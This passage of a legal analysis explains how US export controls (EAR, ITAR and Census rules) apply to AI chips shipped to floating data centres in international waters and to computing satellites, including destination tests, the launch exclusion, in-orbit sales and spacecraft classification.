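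The destination can therefore depend on whether a barge is moored to the seabed. A supplier declares Vietnam for a barge moored 100 nautical miles off its coast, but a barge that holds the same position with thrusters is in international waters. Section 744.7 of the EAR also uses the term "international waters" but does not define it. BIS might well adopt the Census meaning, since BIS counts the US shelf as American on similar grounds.

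The shelf rule is hard to apply where two countries claim the same seabed. For example, China and the Philippines both claim parts of the South China Sea off Palawan. Covered chips need a licence to go to China but not to the Philippines, so an exporter supplying a platform there would need to know whose shelf it was on. The United States has formally rejected most of China's claims in the area since 2020, and BIS would presumably follow that position.

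On the high seas there is no coastal country to name as a ship's destination, so the US rules assign one based mainly on the people behind the vessel. Under the law of the sea, a ship there is mainly subject to the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, but shipowners can choose their flag. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register a large share of the world's merchant fleet, mostly for owners based elsewhere, so an export official can learn very little from a Liberian flag about who will use the chips on board.

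### Ships in port

Section 744.7 covers anything subject to the EAR that an exporter sends to a foreign vessel in port, or for its use. The text is in the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports to and for the use of certain foreign vessels* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations). It applies to ships under construction as well as working ones, so it would cover servers delivered to a shipyard for installation in a hull. The exporter must be able to send the item, without a licence or under a licence exception, to each of these:

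- the country where the vessel is;
- the country where it is registered, or will be once it is built;
- the country that currently controls, leases or charters it, or whose national does.

The rule requires a licence for the shipment if the item would need one for any of these countries. Suppose a Panamanian-flagged ship, chartered to a Dubai company, is in port at Yokohama. Covered chips do not need a licence for Japan or Panama based on the country alone, but they do for the United Arab Emirates. The exporter therefore needs a licence, even if the ship never leaves Japan.

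The list does not include the owner as such. An owner who runs the ship counts as the party in control, but one who has leased it out and given up control does not count. This seems sensible for a floating data centre, because the company that leases the hull and runs the servers matters more than the hull's owner.

The section applies only to vessels "located in any port". If the ship from Yokohama anchored in Japanese waters outside any port, the section would no longer apply, and the exporter would have to consider only Japan under the country rules. BIS probably did not intend to let operators avoid the other two tests by staying out of the harbour. The loophole does not help a Chinese charterer, however, because the headquarters test applies whether or not the ship is in port.

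An exception covers fuel, food, medical supplies, ship's stores, equipment and spare parts for US- or Canadian-registered ships in most foreign ports. The captain, owner or agent must order the goods, and the ship must need them for its "proper operation". A few replacement pumps would easily qualify, but a thousand servers for paying customers would not.

### The 2024 note on platforms in international waters

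BIS wrote the note in response to questions from the space industry. In March 2019 it asked for public comments on its spacecraft controls and received 19, including 12 from major space companies and four from trade associations. Commenters said rockets could now launch from platforms in international waters, as Sea Launch's had done from a converted oil rig. They expected such launches would probably become more common, and asked how BIS would treat shipments to those platforms, especially when countries in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 were involved.

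One commenter complained that the EAR did not make clear where in the ocean the United States ended, so it was hard to tell when taking a rocket out to sea became an export. The commenter added that a US company seemed to need a licence to take its own equipment from US soil into the ocean, even if it kept possession throughout and no foreigner was involved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied more than five years later in its rule on space-related controls, *Export Administration Regulations* (2024). The rule referred the commenter to the existing definitions of "United States" and "export" and added a note to section 744.7. Under the note, sending an item to "a launch platform or facility in international waters" counts as exporting or reexporting it to the country or countries that own or control the platform or facility, or on whose behalf it is operated.

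An exporter applying the note first identifies those countries, then checks whether the item needs a licence for any of them. BIS gave the example of spacecraft and related items, which need a licence for every country in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for most others. Neither the flag nor the distance from shore matters. A joint venture can have several destination countries. BIS did not explain how to combine them, but the safe course is to apply the strictest country's requirements, as the main paragraph of section 744.7 does for ships in port.

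The note also seems to solve the US company's problem. If Americans own and run a platform for themselves, its only destination country is the United States, so none of the country licence requirements applies. Treating a shipment that leaves the United States as an export to the United States is odd, but the result would presumably have satisfied the commenter.

### Whether the note covers a floating data centre

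The uncertainty comes from the words "launch platform or facility", because "launch" may or may not apply to "facility". If it doesn't, the note would cover any facility, including oil rigs, research stations and floating data centres.

The broader reading has some support in the text. The note refers to "items" without limiting them to rockets or satellites, and section 744.7 covers everything subject to the EAR. BIS also wrote that the clarification addresses the issue "primarily as it relates to spacecraft and related items". The word "primarily" suggests that BIS had other cases in mind, or at least did not want to exclude them.

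The narrower reading fits the rest of the record better. BIS headed its explanation "Clarification on Shipments to Launch Platforms Located in International Waters", and both the comments it described there and the licence requirements it cited were about launching and landing spacecraft. If "facility" meant any facility, the words "launch platform" would add almost nothing, because a launch platform is a facility. BIS is also unlikely to have settled the destination of every oil rig on the high seas in a note about spacecraft that doesn't mention oil rigs.

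A court that looked only at the wording and history of the note would probably limit it to launch sites. But the reasoning behind the note applies equally to a facility that runs AI models. BIS had to find a country for goods going to a place outside any country, and it chose the countries behind the facility. BIS could add "data centre" to the note or tell exporters that it reads "facility" broadly. When it published the rule, BIS asked whether the EAR needed further clarifications for international waters, but the note had not changed by August 2026. An exporter with a large order for a floating data centre would do well to get an answer from BIS before shipping.

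Another problem with the wording is that the note refers only to countries, while the rule for ships in port refers to a country "including a national thereof". Read literally, the note would cover platforms that belong to governments but not those of private companies, which would make it useless for most of the industry that asked for it. BIS must have meant the nationality of the companies involved, but the note does not specify how to determine this for a company with its registered office in the Cayman Islands, its headquarters in Dubai and its parent in London.

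If the note covers data centres, it fills part of the gap in the definition of reexport. Moving a rack from one vessel to another in mid-ocean would count as a shipment to a facility in international waters, and therefore as an export or reexport to a country. Selling the rack to a new owner who leaves it in place would fall outside the note, because nobody ships or transmits anything.

### The country on the export declaration

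Exporters file most declarations electronically before the goods leave. If a shipment to international waters has no licence, section 30.6 of the Census rules in the eCFR requires the exporter to declare the nationality of whoever takes control of the goods as the destination. If the exporter has a BIS licence, it enters the end user's country, as shown on the licence.

According to Bostic's 2009 letter, the exporter marks the shipment with the code "IW", for international waters, and for a shipment by sea it also enters one of six "high seas" ports from an official list. If the exporter knows that the goods will go on to a foreign country, it declares that country and also treats it as the destination for licensing. Bostic assumes that BIS licences for the high seas will name a country, which suggests that BIS was already assigning countries to such shipments 15 years before it added the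 note.

The two agencies can still assign different destination countries to the same shipment. For example, a Norwegian company might own a platform that a Singaporean company runs for a Brazilian one. If the BIS note applies, servers for the platform are treated as going to all three countries. But if the Singaporean company takes control of the servers, the Census declaration lists only Singapore. An exporter who checked the licence requirements only for the declared country could miss a stricter requirement for another.

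The Census rules and the EAR also differ on when an export takes place. If an American owner sells a vessel to a foreign buyer while the vessel is outside the United States, the Census rules require a declaration and treat the date of sale as the date of export. The destination is the new owner's country, whatever flag the vessel flies. The EAR's definition of an export includes certain changes in the ownership of a spacecraft but has no matching provision for ships. The Census rule does not make these sales subject to a licence requirement, because it governs only declarations.

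The Census Bureau does not require a declaration for goods going to international waters if a US citizen, permanent resident or company will take control of them. A US company can therefore take covered chips to its own drifting platform without filing one, unless another agency requires it. As a result, the government's export data may not show how many chips are in international waters.

| Rule | Location | Flag | Owner | Operator or charterer |
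|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.7, vessels in port | Counts | Counts | Only if in control | Counts |
| 2024 note, facilities in international waters | Does not count | Does not count | Counts | Counts if in control, or if the facility runs on its behalf |
| Census, goods for international waters | Does not count | Does not count | Only if it takes control of the goods | Counts if it takes control of the goods |
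| Census, vessels sold abroad | Does not count | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

### Ship's stores, equipment and temporary voyages

Licence exception AVS, short for aircraft, vessels and spacecraft, is meant to spare ships from needing a licence every time they take a controlled item on board for their own use. The eCFR's *Aircraft, vessels and spacecraft (AVS)* includes three permissions that could matter for a floating data centre.

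**Ship's stores** are the food, medicine and other supplies for a ship's outgoing voyage and immediate return. They include the "slop chest", a small stock of clothes and other goods for sale to the crew. AI servers could not plausibly count as ship's stores.

The exception for **permanent equipment** is more promising. It covers equipment and spare parts that a vessel needs for its proper operation, unless the vessel is registered in a D:1 country or Cuba, or is owned, controlled, chartered or leased by such a country or its nationals. Servers on a data centre barge may not qualify, because the text refers to the operation of the vessel, and a barge can float, stay moored and keep its lights on without them. An operator could argue that the barge is not operating properly without its servers, since computing is its purpose. The case for a navigation computer on an autonomous ship would be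 much stronger.

On a **temporary voyage**, a US-flagged ship can itself leave the country without a licence if it is not leaving to be sold or leased to foreigners, will keep its flag and will take no part in foreign military activity. The exporter must keep the right to hire the crew, dispatch the ship, choose its routes and arrange its main maintenance. The ship may not carry anything from the United States that needs a licence and does not have one, or stay in any country for more than 14 consecutive days. A cargo ship can usually stay within that limit, but a floating data centre with a long-term berth and a cable to shore would exceed it.

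Most of this makes little practical difference for covered chips. The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists the only exceptions that exporters may use to send these chips to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, other than a few close partners. AVS is not on the list. The same limits apply to shipments that fall under the headquarters test. If an American ship called at Dubai with covered servers on board, the servers would probably need a licence, even if the ship itself qualified for AVS.

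The list includes an exception for replacement parts, so an operator that obtained its servers lawfully may be able to replace a failed chip without a new licence.

For most other countries, covered chips need no licence on the basis of destination, so AVS is unnecessary. That leaves Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The July 2026 text of the restrictions predates the licence requirement for these countries and does not name them. Even if a barge there can still use AVS, its operator would have to show that the vessel itself needed the servers.

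### One barge in three situations

Suppose a supplier in California has an order for racks of covered chips that will go on a Liberian-flagged barge. A company in Singapore owns and runs the barge and has no foreign parent.

The barge is anchored in Malaysian waters, five nautical miles off the coast and outside any port. Its location makes Malaysia the destination country for the chips, so the supplier needs a licence. If the owner had an ultimate parent in the United States, the supplier might only have to report the shipment, under the exclusion that Morrison Foerster describes.

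If the barge moves into port, section 744.7 also requires the supplier to check whether the chips would need a licence to go to Liberia or Singapore. Covered chips don't need one for Liberia but do for Singapore, so the operator's nationality becomes a second reason for the licence.

**Moored on the high seas.** The owner now tows the empty barge beyond every country's continental shelf before the racks arrive. Mooring there is difficult because the water is often several kilometres deep. Malaysia is no longer a possible destination country, the port test no longer applies, and the flag still has no effect.

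If the 2024 note covers data centres, Singapore is the destination because a Singaporean company owns and controls the barge, so the supplier needs a licence. If the note covers only launch sites, no country licence requirement applies as written. The headquarters test doesn't apply either, because the company is not from Macau or a D:5 country. Other end-user and end-use controls could still require a licence, but the supplier may not need one for an ordinary commercial customer.

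The supplier would still have to file a declaration. Under the Census rule, the declaration would list Singapore as the destination, because the company taking control of the racks is Singaporean. The supplier would therefore be declaring an export of advanced AI chips to a country for which they normally need a licence, while claiming that this export didn't need one. It should expect questions even if that claim is legally correct.

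**Chartered to a Chinese company.** If a company headquartered in Shanghai charters the barge and takes delivery of the racks, the headquarters test applies to that company as the operator, so the supplier needs a licence wherever the barge is. The Liberian flag and the Singaporean owner do not change this. Officials would presume denial of a licence application, as with other Chinese facilities outside China.

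The type of charter can matter for the headquarters test, because the supplier has to find out who will receive and use the servers. Under a bareboat charter, the Chinese company takes over the barge and runs it with its own crew. Under a time charter, the Singaporean owner keeps the crew and operates the barge for the customer, which makes the recipient and user less obvious. Section 744.7 covers both types of charter in port because it depends on who is "chartering" the vessel.

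The order of events matters even more. Suppose the racks are already lawfully on board when the charter begins. If the barge is in Malaysian waters when the Chinese company takes over the servers, the handover is a transfer (in-country) and needs a licence. If the handover happens on the high seas, on a literal reading there is no export, reexport or transfer (in-country) for the headquarters test to apply to, and the 2024 note does not create one.

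The parties could not safely plan this in advance. If the California supplier knew when it shipped the racks that the Chinese company would take them over, that company was the intended end user, and the supplier needed a licence before the racks left port.

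## Why launching a chip is not an export, and what still counts as one

Launching an item into space is not an export under US law, so a company can send a rack of covered chips into orbit from Florida without an export licence. The exclusion covers little besides the launch itself. Sending a satellite to a foreign launch site is an export, and so are some sales of satellites already in orbit.

The first activity listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* is "Launching a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space." The words "other item" clearly cover chips. The licence requirements for covered chips apply only to an export, a reexport or a transfer (in-country), so none applies to the launch. The ITAR contain the same exclusion in the same words, in the eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports,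 reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, so the exclusion covers military satellites too.

### A rule written for rocket companies

Congress created the exclusion to make private launches easier. In September 1982 Space Services, a Houston company, launched Conestoga, the first privately funded rocket to reach space, from an island off the Texas coast. It came down in the Gulf of Mexico a few minutes later. Before the flight the company had to get approvals from several federal agencies, including an arms export licence from the State Department, which treated a rocket leaving the country as an export.

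The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 made the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing private launches and established that a launch is not in itself an export. The current provision, section 50919(f), goes back to that act, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. It originally covered only launches, but in 1998 Congress added vehicles that return to Earth. A vehicle or payload now "is not, because of the launch or reentry, an export or import".

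The exclusion makes sense for a rocket because a launch from American soil doesn't put the payload in another country or in foreign hands, and the owner usually keeps controlling it by radio. But the words "because of the launch" limit the exclusion, so a company may still export a satellite in another way, such as by selling it.

The statute has one exception, which concerns customs duties and does not affect export licences. If a company launches a payload under foreign trade zone procedures, customs officials treat the launch as an export. Companies can hold imported goods in these zones without paying duty until the goods enter the American market, so the exception presumably lets the owner of a foreign-built satellite launch it from Florida without paying import duty.

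The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the exclusion in its current place when it rewrote its basic definitions in the 2016 rule *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. According to *Get Ready Here They Come*, a note from the law firm Wiley, BIS gathered several existing exclusions into section 734.18, but the State Department did not make a similar change at the time. The department made one later.

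The space launch statute defines a launch as placing a vehicle and any payload in space "from Earth". A company that uses a robotic spacecraft to move a rack from one satellite to another is not launching it, so it can't rely on the launch exclusion. It might not need the exclusion, because the move, like one between two ships in mid-ocean, is hard to call a reexport.

### Foreign factories and launch sites

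If a company in Texas sends its satellite to Rocket Lab's launch site in New Zealand, or loose chips to a satellite factory in Korea, the shipment is an export to that country. This is true even though the hardware will spend a few weeks there and several years in orbit.

A foreign launch site can count as a final destination rather than just a stop on the way to one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014), which brought most commercial satellites back under the EAR, explains that a spacecraft has two potential countries of ultimate destination, the country of launch and the country that will control the spacecraft afterwards. If a Brazilian company buys a satellite in Texas and has it launched from India, the exporter has to consider both India and Brazil.

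The same two countries matter for foreign-built satellites with American parts. A French company that built a satellite with one of the more sensitive US-made spacecraft parts would need a US licence to launch it from China, even if it kept the satellite, because such parts have no de minimis threshold for D:5 countries.

A foreign launch also involves safeguards that date from a 1998 law, which Congress passed after American satellite makers helped China investigate failed launches of Chinese rockets. Under the 2014 rule, an application to export a satellite for launch must normally include a technology protection plan approved by the Defense Department and an encryption protection plan approved by the National Security Agency. The Defense Department must also arrange to monitor the launch. For launches in NATO and certain other allied countries, the exporter can instead submit a document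 showing that the Defense Department considers these steps unnecessary.

Separately, under the ITAR, an American engineer who helps a foreign team attach a satellite to its rocket is providing a "defense service", which needs the State Department's approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that this applies regardless of who owns the satellite, where it was built or which agency controls its export.

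Foreign owners can avoid much of this by launching from the United States. If a Japanese company brings its satellite to Florida, the satellite becomes subject to the EAR on arrival, because everything in the country is. Launching it is still not an export. But if the launch is cancelled, returning the satellite to Japan is an export. A licence exception for temporary imports may cover the return, provided nobody has altered the satellite since it arrived.

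### Selling a satellite

An item can also become an export without moving. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a person in the United States exports a spacecraft by transferring its "registration, control, or ownership" in either of these cases:

- The spacecraft is not eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for shipments to close allies, and the recipient is "a person in or a national of any other country".
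- It is any "other spacecraft subject to the EAR", and the recipient is in, or a national of, a D:5 country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) applies the same test when a person outside the United States makes the transfer, which is then a reexport. The export definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) still had this wording in February 2026.

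Transferring a satellite's registration, ownership or control to another country is an export, even if the other two don't change. Registration means the satellite's entry in a national register of space objects, which countries keep under a UN treaty. If a Chinese bank buys a satellite from an American company and leases it straight back, the sale is an export because ownership has changed, even though the same engineers still fly the satellite. If a Chinese company takes over the flying while the American company remains the owner, that is also an export because control has changed.

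For most satellites that carry AI chips, whether a sale counts as an export depends on the buyer's country. Selling an ordinary computing satellite to a buyer in Japan or Brazil is not an export, but selling one to a buyer in China is. The definition doesn't require the satellite to be in orbit, so selling it to a Chinese company while it is still in a Texas factory is also an export.

It is less clear which satellites fall under the stricter test for all foreign buyers. The definition's main wording covers the sale to any foreigner of spacecraft that aren't eligible for STA, but a parenthesis describes these as spacecraft that service, assemble or supply other spacecraft. Under its October 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also excludes several kinds of Earth-observation satellite from STA unless it has specifically approved them. These include satellites with optics between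 0.35 and 0.50 metres across, and those with sensors that detect wavelengths beyond the near infrared. If an unapproved satellite of this kind uses AI chips to analyse its own pictures, the main wording covers its sale, but the parenthesis suggests the sale isn't covered. A cautious seller would follow the main wording.

The State Department's rule for satellites on its own list is simpler and stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 123.8 Special controls on vessels, aircraft and satellites*, transferring registration or control to any foreign person is an export, wherever the satellite is. The Office of Space Commerce and Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to U.S. Export Controls for the Commercial Space Industry* (2017) uses one definition for both systems, under which any transfer of a satellite from a US person to a foreign person is an export. A company that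 relied on this guide would think it needed permission for many sales that require none under the EAR.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once described its rule more broadly. When a company asked in 2014 how the EAR would treat sales in orbit, BIS replied that it controlled transfers of registration or "operational control" between residents of different countries. It added that nobody had applied this part of the definition since 1999, when jurisdiction over satellites moved to the State Department, and that it would need refinement as new kinds of business appeared. The 2016 definition is much narrower but still doesn't explain what control means.

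Under the 2014 reply, BIS would look at where a company resides, for example where it is incorporated or has its main place of business. If a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company buys an ordinary computing satellite in orbit, the buyer is arguably in Singapore, which is not in D:5, so there is no export or reexport. The headquarters test would cover the Shanghai parent, but it applies only when there is an export or reexport. BIS could respond that the parent has acquired control of the satellite, which would be convincing if the parent's staff sent the commands. Macau raises a similar problem, because the headquarters test names it alongside the D:5 countries but the spacecraft definitions do not.

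The satellite itself must also be subject to the EAR. The one US-made AI chip in the $20 million Japanese satellite discussed earlier was too small a share of the satellite's value to bring it under the regulations. If that satellite also contains no sensitive US spacecraft parts, its owner can sell it in orbit to a Chinese company without reexporting a "spacecraft subject to the EAR".

### Technology, ground equipment and radio links

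A satellite's builder can also export technology without sending any hardware abroad. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled design data to a foreign colleague in the same room, that is a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. The rule also covers source code, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs.

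After a sale, the buyer will probably need the builder's help, and only some of that help is controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2014 that ordinary steps after launch, such as raising a satellite's orbit, do not involve controlled technology. Telemetry about the satellite's health, such as temperatures and battery levels, does not either. Repair technology is controlled, including the analysis of faults in orbit "beyond established procedures". If a cooling pump fails, the Texas builder can share the temperature data with its customer in Tokyo, but it may need authorisation to use the design to explain why the pump failed.

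In 2024 BIS added an entry for technology needed to operate many specially designed spacecraft parts or to analyse their failures. The line between routine operation and controlled technology is therefore less clear for a part than for a whole satellite.

Equipment on the ground follows the ordinary export rules. A control system designed to command a satellite is a controlled item, and shipping one to Tokyo is an export to Japan. A company may therefore need authorisation to deliver a satellite's control system even when it needs none to sell the satellite in orbit.

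The launch exclusion does not cover radio links either. The basic definition of an export includes a "transmission out of the United States", so a company that sends controlled software to its satellite after launch may be exporting it. Section 734.18 separately excludes technology and software secured with end-to-end encryption, even when the sender and recipient are the same person. This would suit a company storing encrypted files on its own satellite, but it is less certain to help if the satellite decrypts the software and a foreign customer can then read it.

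### Return to Earth, and the Moon

When a satellite or capsule lands in Utah, its return is not an import under the space launch statute. Landing abroad is harder to classify. Varda Space Industries, a California company, has landed capsules in South Australia. Suppose one carried covered chips from a US launch site. Under the statute, the launch would not be an export and the reentry would not be an import, but the statute has no rule that delivering the chips to Australia by way of orbit is not an export. The words "in any manner" in the EAR's definition of an export seem broad enough to cover the whole trip.

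The exclusion covers only what would be an export "because of the launch", so delivering chips to another country by rocket is still an export, as it would be by any other vehicle. If the exclusion covered everything that follows a launch, a company could send H200s from Texas to Shanghai by rocket without a licence, which would be absurd. Such a flight would count as a launch because the statutory definition includes suborbital flights, and the US military has been studying rockets that could carry cargo between continents in about an hour.

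In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added notes to two spacecraft entries, under which equipment operating on the Moon or another celestial body gets the same classification as it would on Earth. BIS gave the example of a rover, which generally has no special features that would justify classifying it differently on the Moon.

The notes determine only how an item is classified. A server in a lunar data centre would have the same classification as one in Ohio, but the notes would not make any country its destination. They could even make it easier for the server's American owner to sell it to a Chinese company, because the rules on transferring spacecraft do not apply if the server counts as a computer and not as a spacecraft. The notes don't apply to satellites in orbit, because an orbit is not a celestial body.

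### One satellite from the foundry to a Chinese buyer

Suppose a company in Texas builds an ordinary computing satellite around covered chips from Taiwan. It launches the satellite from Florida and later sells it to a company in Tokyo, which sells it on to a company in Shanghai.

| Event | Is it an export, reexport or transfer? | Does BIS have to authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips go from Taiwan to Texas | No, because the United States is not a foreign country | No |
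| The company assembles the satellite in Texas | Not for the hardware | No |
| A foreign engineer in Texas receives controlled design data | Yes, a deemed export | Usually, by licence or licence exception |
| The satellite travels to Florida | No | No |
| The satellite goes into orbit | No | No |
| The Tokyo company buys the satellite in orbit | No | No |
| Control equipment and design data go to Tokyo | Yes, exports to Japan | Usually, by licence or licence exception |
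| The Shanghai company buys the satellite | Yes, a reexport to China | Yes, by licence |

The chips are subject to the EAR throughout. The satellite is of US origin, so it also stays subject to the EAR after the sale to Tokyo, and its Japanese owner needs a US licence to sell it to Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security would almost certainly refuse, because it concluded in 2014 that the law allowing satellites to be removed from the State Department's list requires it to deny licences for spacecraft going to China.

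The Texas company can't protect itself by selling through Tokyo if it knows about the second sale in advance, because the EAR forbid anyone to sell an item with knowledge that a violation is about to occur.

Covered chips need a licence to go to the United Arab Emirates, which is in Country Group D:4 but not in D:5. If the Texas company instead first sells the satellite in orbit to a company in Abu Dhabi, there is no export, so on a literal reading that requirement doesn't apply. The buyer could then acquire chips in orbit that it would need a licence to receive at home. The same is true for a buyer in Saudi Arabia.

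BIS has explained that when someone exports a spacecraft, the country controlling it after launch is one of its destinations. BIS might apply the same reasoning to a satellite launched from Florida, but that satellite may never be exported. BIS would have a stronger claim to control the equipment used to command the satellite, because the Texas company does have to export it. Restricting that equipment still would not stop a buyer who could command the satellite with equipment from elsewhere.

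### Who controls a hosted payload

A hosted payload is equipment that flies on someone else's satellite and uses its power, cooling and communications. Suppose an American company operates a satellite carrying a Korean company's module of covered chips. The Korean company sells the module to a company in Shanghai. The module stays on the satellite, which the American company still operates.

The wording favours the view that this is not a reexport. The definition refers to transferring a "spacecraft", which the control list treats as distinct from a spacecraft payload, and the satellite's registration and ownership have not changed. By comparison, under the licence exception for temporary flights in the eCFR, a US-registered aircraft may not leave the country for the sale or lease of operational control of the aircraft "or its equipment, parts, accessories, or components" to foreigners. The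 spacecraft definitions have no similar phrase.

The answer could change if the module dominates the satellite. On an orbital data centre, the computing module may account for most of the cost and be the only reason for the flight. The hosting contract might let the module's owner decide when the satellite computes, where it points its antennas and when it leaves orbit. The Shanghai company would then largely control the satellite in the ordinary sense, even though an American company sent the commands.

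BIS could adapt the list of rights that an exporter must keep over a ship on a temporary voyage. For a satellite, the equivalent rights would be to send flight commands, change the orbit, cut the module's power and replace the operator. If the American company keeps all these rights and the module's owner chooses only what the chips compute, the American company probably keeps control of the spacecraft. It is less clear who has control if the company must obey the owner's instructions on everything except safety.

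Suppose the Korean company keeps its module and the American company sells the rest of the satellite to a Chinese operator. That sale is an export because it transfers ownership of a spacecraft to a company in a D:5 country. But the operator may be unable to use the chips if the Korean company holds the encryption keys. The definition therefore covers the sale that gives China little or no computing power but, read literally, does not cover the sale of the module itself.

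After the module is sold, the American host would still have to decide whether to keep supplying the power and radio links the chips need to run. Selling computing time raises the separate issue of remote access, but even a host that only supplies electricity would want a say in who owns the module. It can get one by signing a hosting contract before launch that requires its consent to any sale.

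## Which rules govern a satellite that carries AI chips

A US company can ship an H200 to a buyer in Chile without a licence, but it needs one to ship a satellite with the chip built in. For a buyer in Shanghai, officials will consider an application for the chip but refuse one for the satellite. Some satellites fall under State Department rules instead of the EAR.

The table shows what usually applies when a company ships hardware from the United States to an ordinary commercial buyer headquartered in the country concerned.

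| Item | To Japan | To Chile | To China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 on its own (EAR, 3A090) | No licence | No licence | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| Ordinary computing satellite (EAR, 9A515) | Licence exception for allies, or a licence | Licence | Licence, with a policy of denial |
| Satellite on the munitions list (ITAR) | State Department approval | State Department approval | State Department approval, with a policy of denial |

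### To the State Department and back

By the end of 1996, the Commerce Department licensed nearly all commercial communications satellites. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built satellite, had crashed seconds after launch. Engineers from Loral, which built the satellite, and from Hughes helped review the accident without a State Department licence. In response, Congress put every satellite and satellite part on the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of military goods, from March 1999, giving television satellites the same legal status as missiles.

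A law of January 2013 removed this requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then moved radiation-hardened chips to the EAR on 27 June 2014 and returned most civil satellites to it on 10 November. BIS moved the chips sooner because manufacturers feared that their next ordinary commercial products would accidentally exceed the military thresholds. They would then have had to register with the State Department and get ITAR licences for chips with no military purpose.

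### Satellites on the munitions list

The munitions list takes precedence over the Commerce Control List wherever the two overlap, so anyone classifying a satellite has to start there. Category XV of the munitions list describes spacecraft mainly by what they can do. It includes satellites that gather signals intelligence, attack other satellites or carry telescopes with an aperture of more than half a metre. It has no threshold for computing power, so computing power alone does not put a satellite full of Rubin chips in the category.

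The software on those chips can affect which rules apply. Category XV includes satellites that autonomously detect and track moving objects on the ground, in the air or in space, in real time, with imaging, infrared, radar or laser systems. AI chips are well suited to this work. An Earth-observation satellite that uses them to discard cloudy pictures does not meet the description, but one with identical hardware that tracks ships as it passes overhead may.

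Another entry covers satellites designed to work together as one "virtual" satellite with a function on the list. Starmind's satellites would not fit this description just by sharing computing work. But if a company designed a constellation in which some satellites photographed aircraft and others ran the tracking software, the satellites without cameras could also fall under Category XV. A company that is unsure can ask the State Department for a ruling.

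A satellite or hosted payload is also normally on the US Munitions List if the Defense Department pays a company to develop it, even if its functions are ordinary. There are exceptions for items already in production, items that the State Department has ruled are outside the ITAR, and items that the contract identifies as being for both civil and military use. A start-up that wants to sell its orbital servers commercially should make sure the contract identifies them as being for both uses before it signs.

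A company that makes anything on the munitions list must register with the State Department, even if it never exports. It also needs approval before it gives controlled technical data to a foreign engineer, including one it employs in the United States.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a satellite under the EAR remains under the EAR when a company exports it with a hosted military payload listed under the ITAR built in. Technical data about the payload remain under the ITAR, and removing the payload needs State Department authorisation. The owner would need that authorisation before a robotic spacecraft moved the payload to another satellite.

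### The Commerce Department's entries for spacecraft

A civil satellite that is not on the munitions list normally falls under ECCN 9A515. The first four parts of that entry's paragraph .a cover certain sensing satellites and those that service other spacecraft, and the fifth covers the rest. Starcloud's satellite would presumably fall under the fifth part, as would Starmind's satellites if they have no listed sensors.

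A separate entry, 9A004, covers the International Space Station and the James Webb Space Telescope. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that the entry also covers commercial space stations where people do experiments or stay as tourists. Axiom's planned station would fall under 9A004, but an uncrewed satellite would not.

Exporting a satellite under 9A515 originally required a licence for every country except Canada. The requirement no longer applies to Australia or the United Kingdom (Mannino and Perry, 2026, *U.S. space export controls*). The Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception for close allies covers most shipments to countries such as Japan, provided the buyer first accepts its conditions in writing.

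These rules are strict for a civilian product because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2014, any satellite's orbit makes it "a platform with a global reach" that could carry a different payload with military uses. Companies later asked for lighter treatment of CubeSats, small satellites built from standard ten-centimetre cubes, arguing that anyone could buy them off the shelf. The Bureau refused to relax the rules for CubeSats as a group because some have functions it wants to control, so a computing satellite is not exempt just because it is small.

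### When the chip keeps its own classification

An AI chip controlled under 3A090, such as an H100, stays under that entry even if its buyer plans to launch it on a satellite, unless it meets the radiation thresholds in paragraph .d or .e of 9A515, the entry for spacecraft. Paragraph .x of 9A515 includes most parts that are "specially designed" for satellites, but it excludes microelectronic circuits.

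Once a chip is part of a complete satellite, the satellite's classification applies. Under a long-standing BIS interpretation, the licence for an assembled machine also covers its normal components, so the exporter of a computing satellite applies for a licence for the satellite and does not need another for each chip. The interpretation does not cover parts that a company builds in to avoid a licence. For example, a supplier that bolted spare servers to a cheap satellite to ship them to Dubai would still need a licence for the servers. If chips are later removed from a satellite, 3A090 applies to them again.

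A server built only for satellites, such as Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, is harder to classify. On the ground, a rack of covered chips falls under 4A090. But 9A515.x excludes circuits but not whole computers, and BIS tells exporters to check the spacecraft entries before most others. A literal reading of these rules could put Kyber Galaxy under 9A515.x instead of 4A090.

This would make little difference for a sale to China, where the policy for spacecraft parts is stricter than the policy for H200s. It could matter for a sale to Japan, because most parts under paragraph .x have needed no licence for export to close allies since October 2024, and the headquarters test does not cover 9A515. A supplier might therefore be able to ship orbital servers to a Shanghai company's Japanese subsidiary without the licence it would need for the version used on the ground.

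BIS can't have intended this, since it extended the chip controls to other product categories in 2023 to close this kind of loophole. It could argue that 4A090 describes the server more exactly, or that the server has too much in common with the ground version to be specially designed for satellites. The second argument is weaker for Kyber Galaxy, which differs from the ground version in size, cooling system and level of radiation protection. A supplier would take a large risk by relying on the literal reading without first getting a formal classification from BIS.

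### How much radiation a chip can take

Radiation harms chips in orbit in two main ways. It slowly damages the material, and single particles can flip bits or cause a destructive short circuit. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads, a unit of absorbed energy.

To fall under 9A515.d, a chip must meet all five of these thresholds, which the Bureau of Industry and Security restated in 2024:

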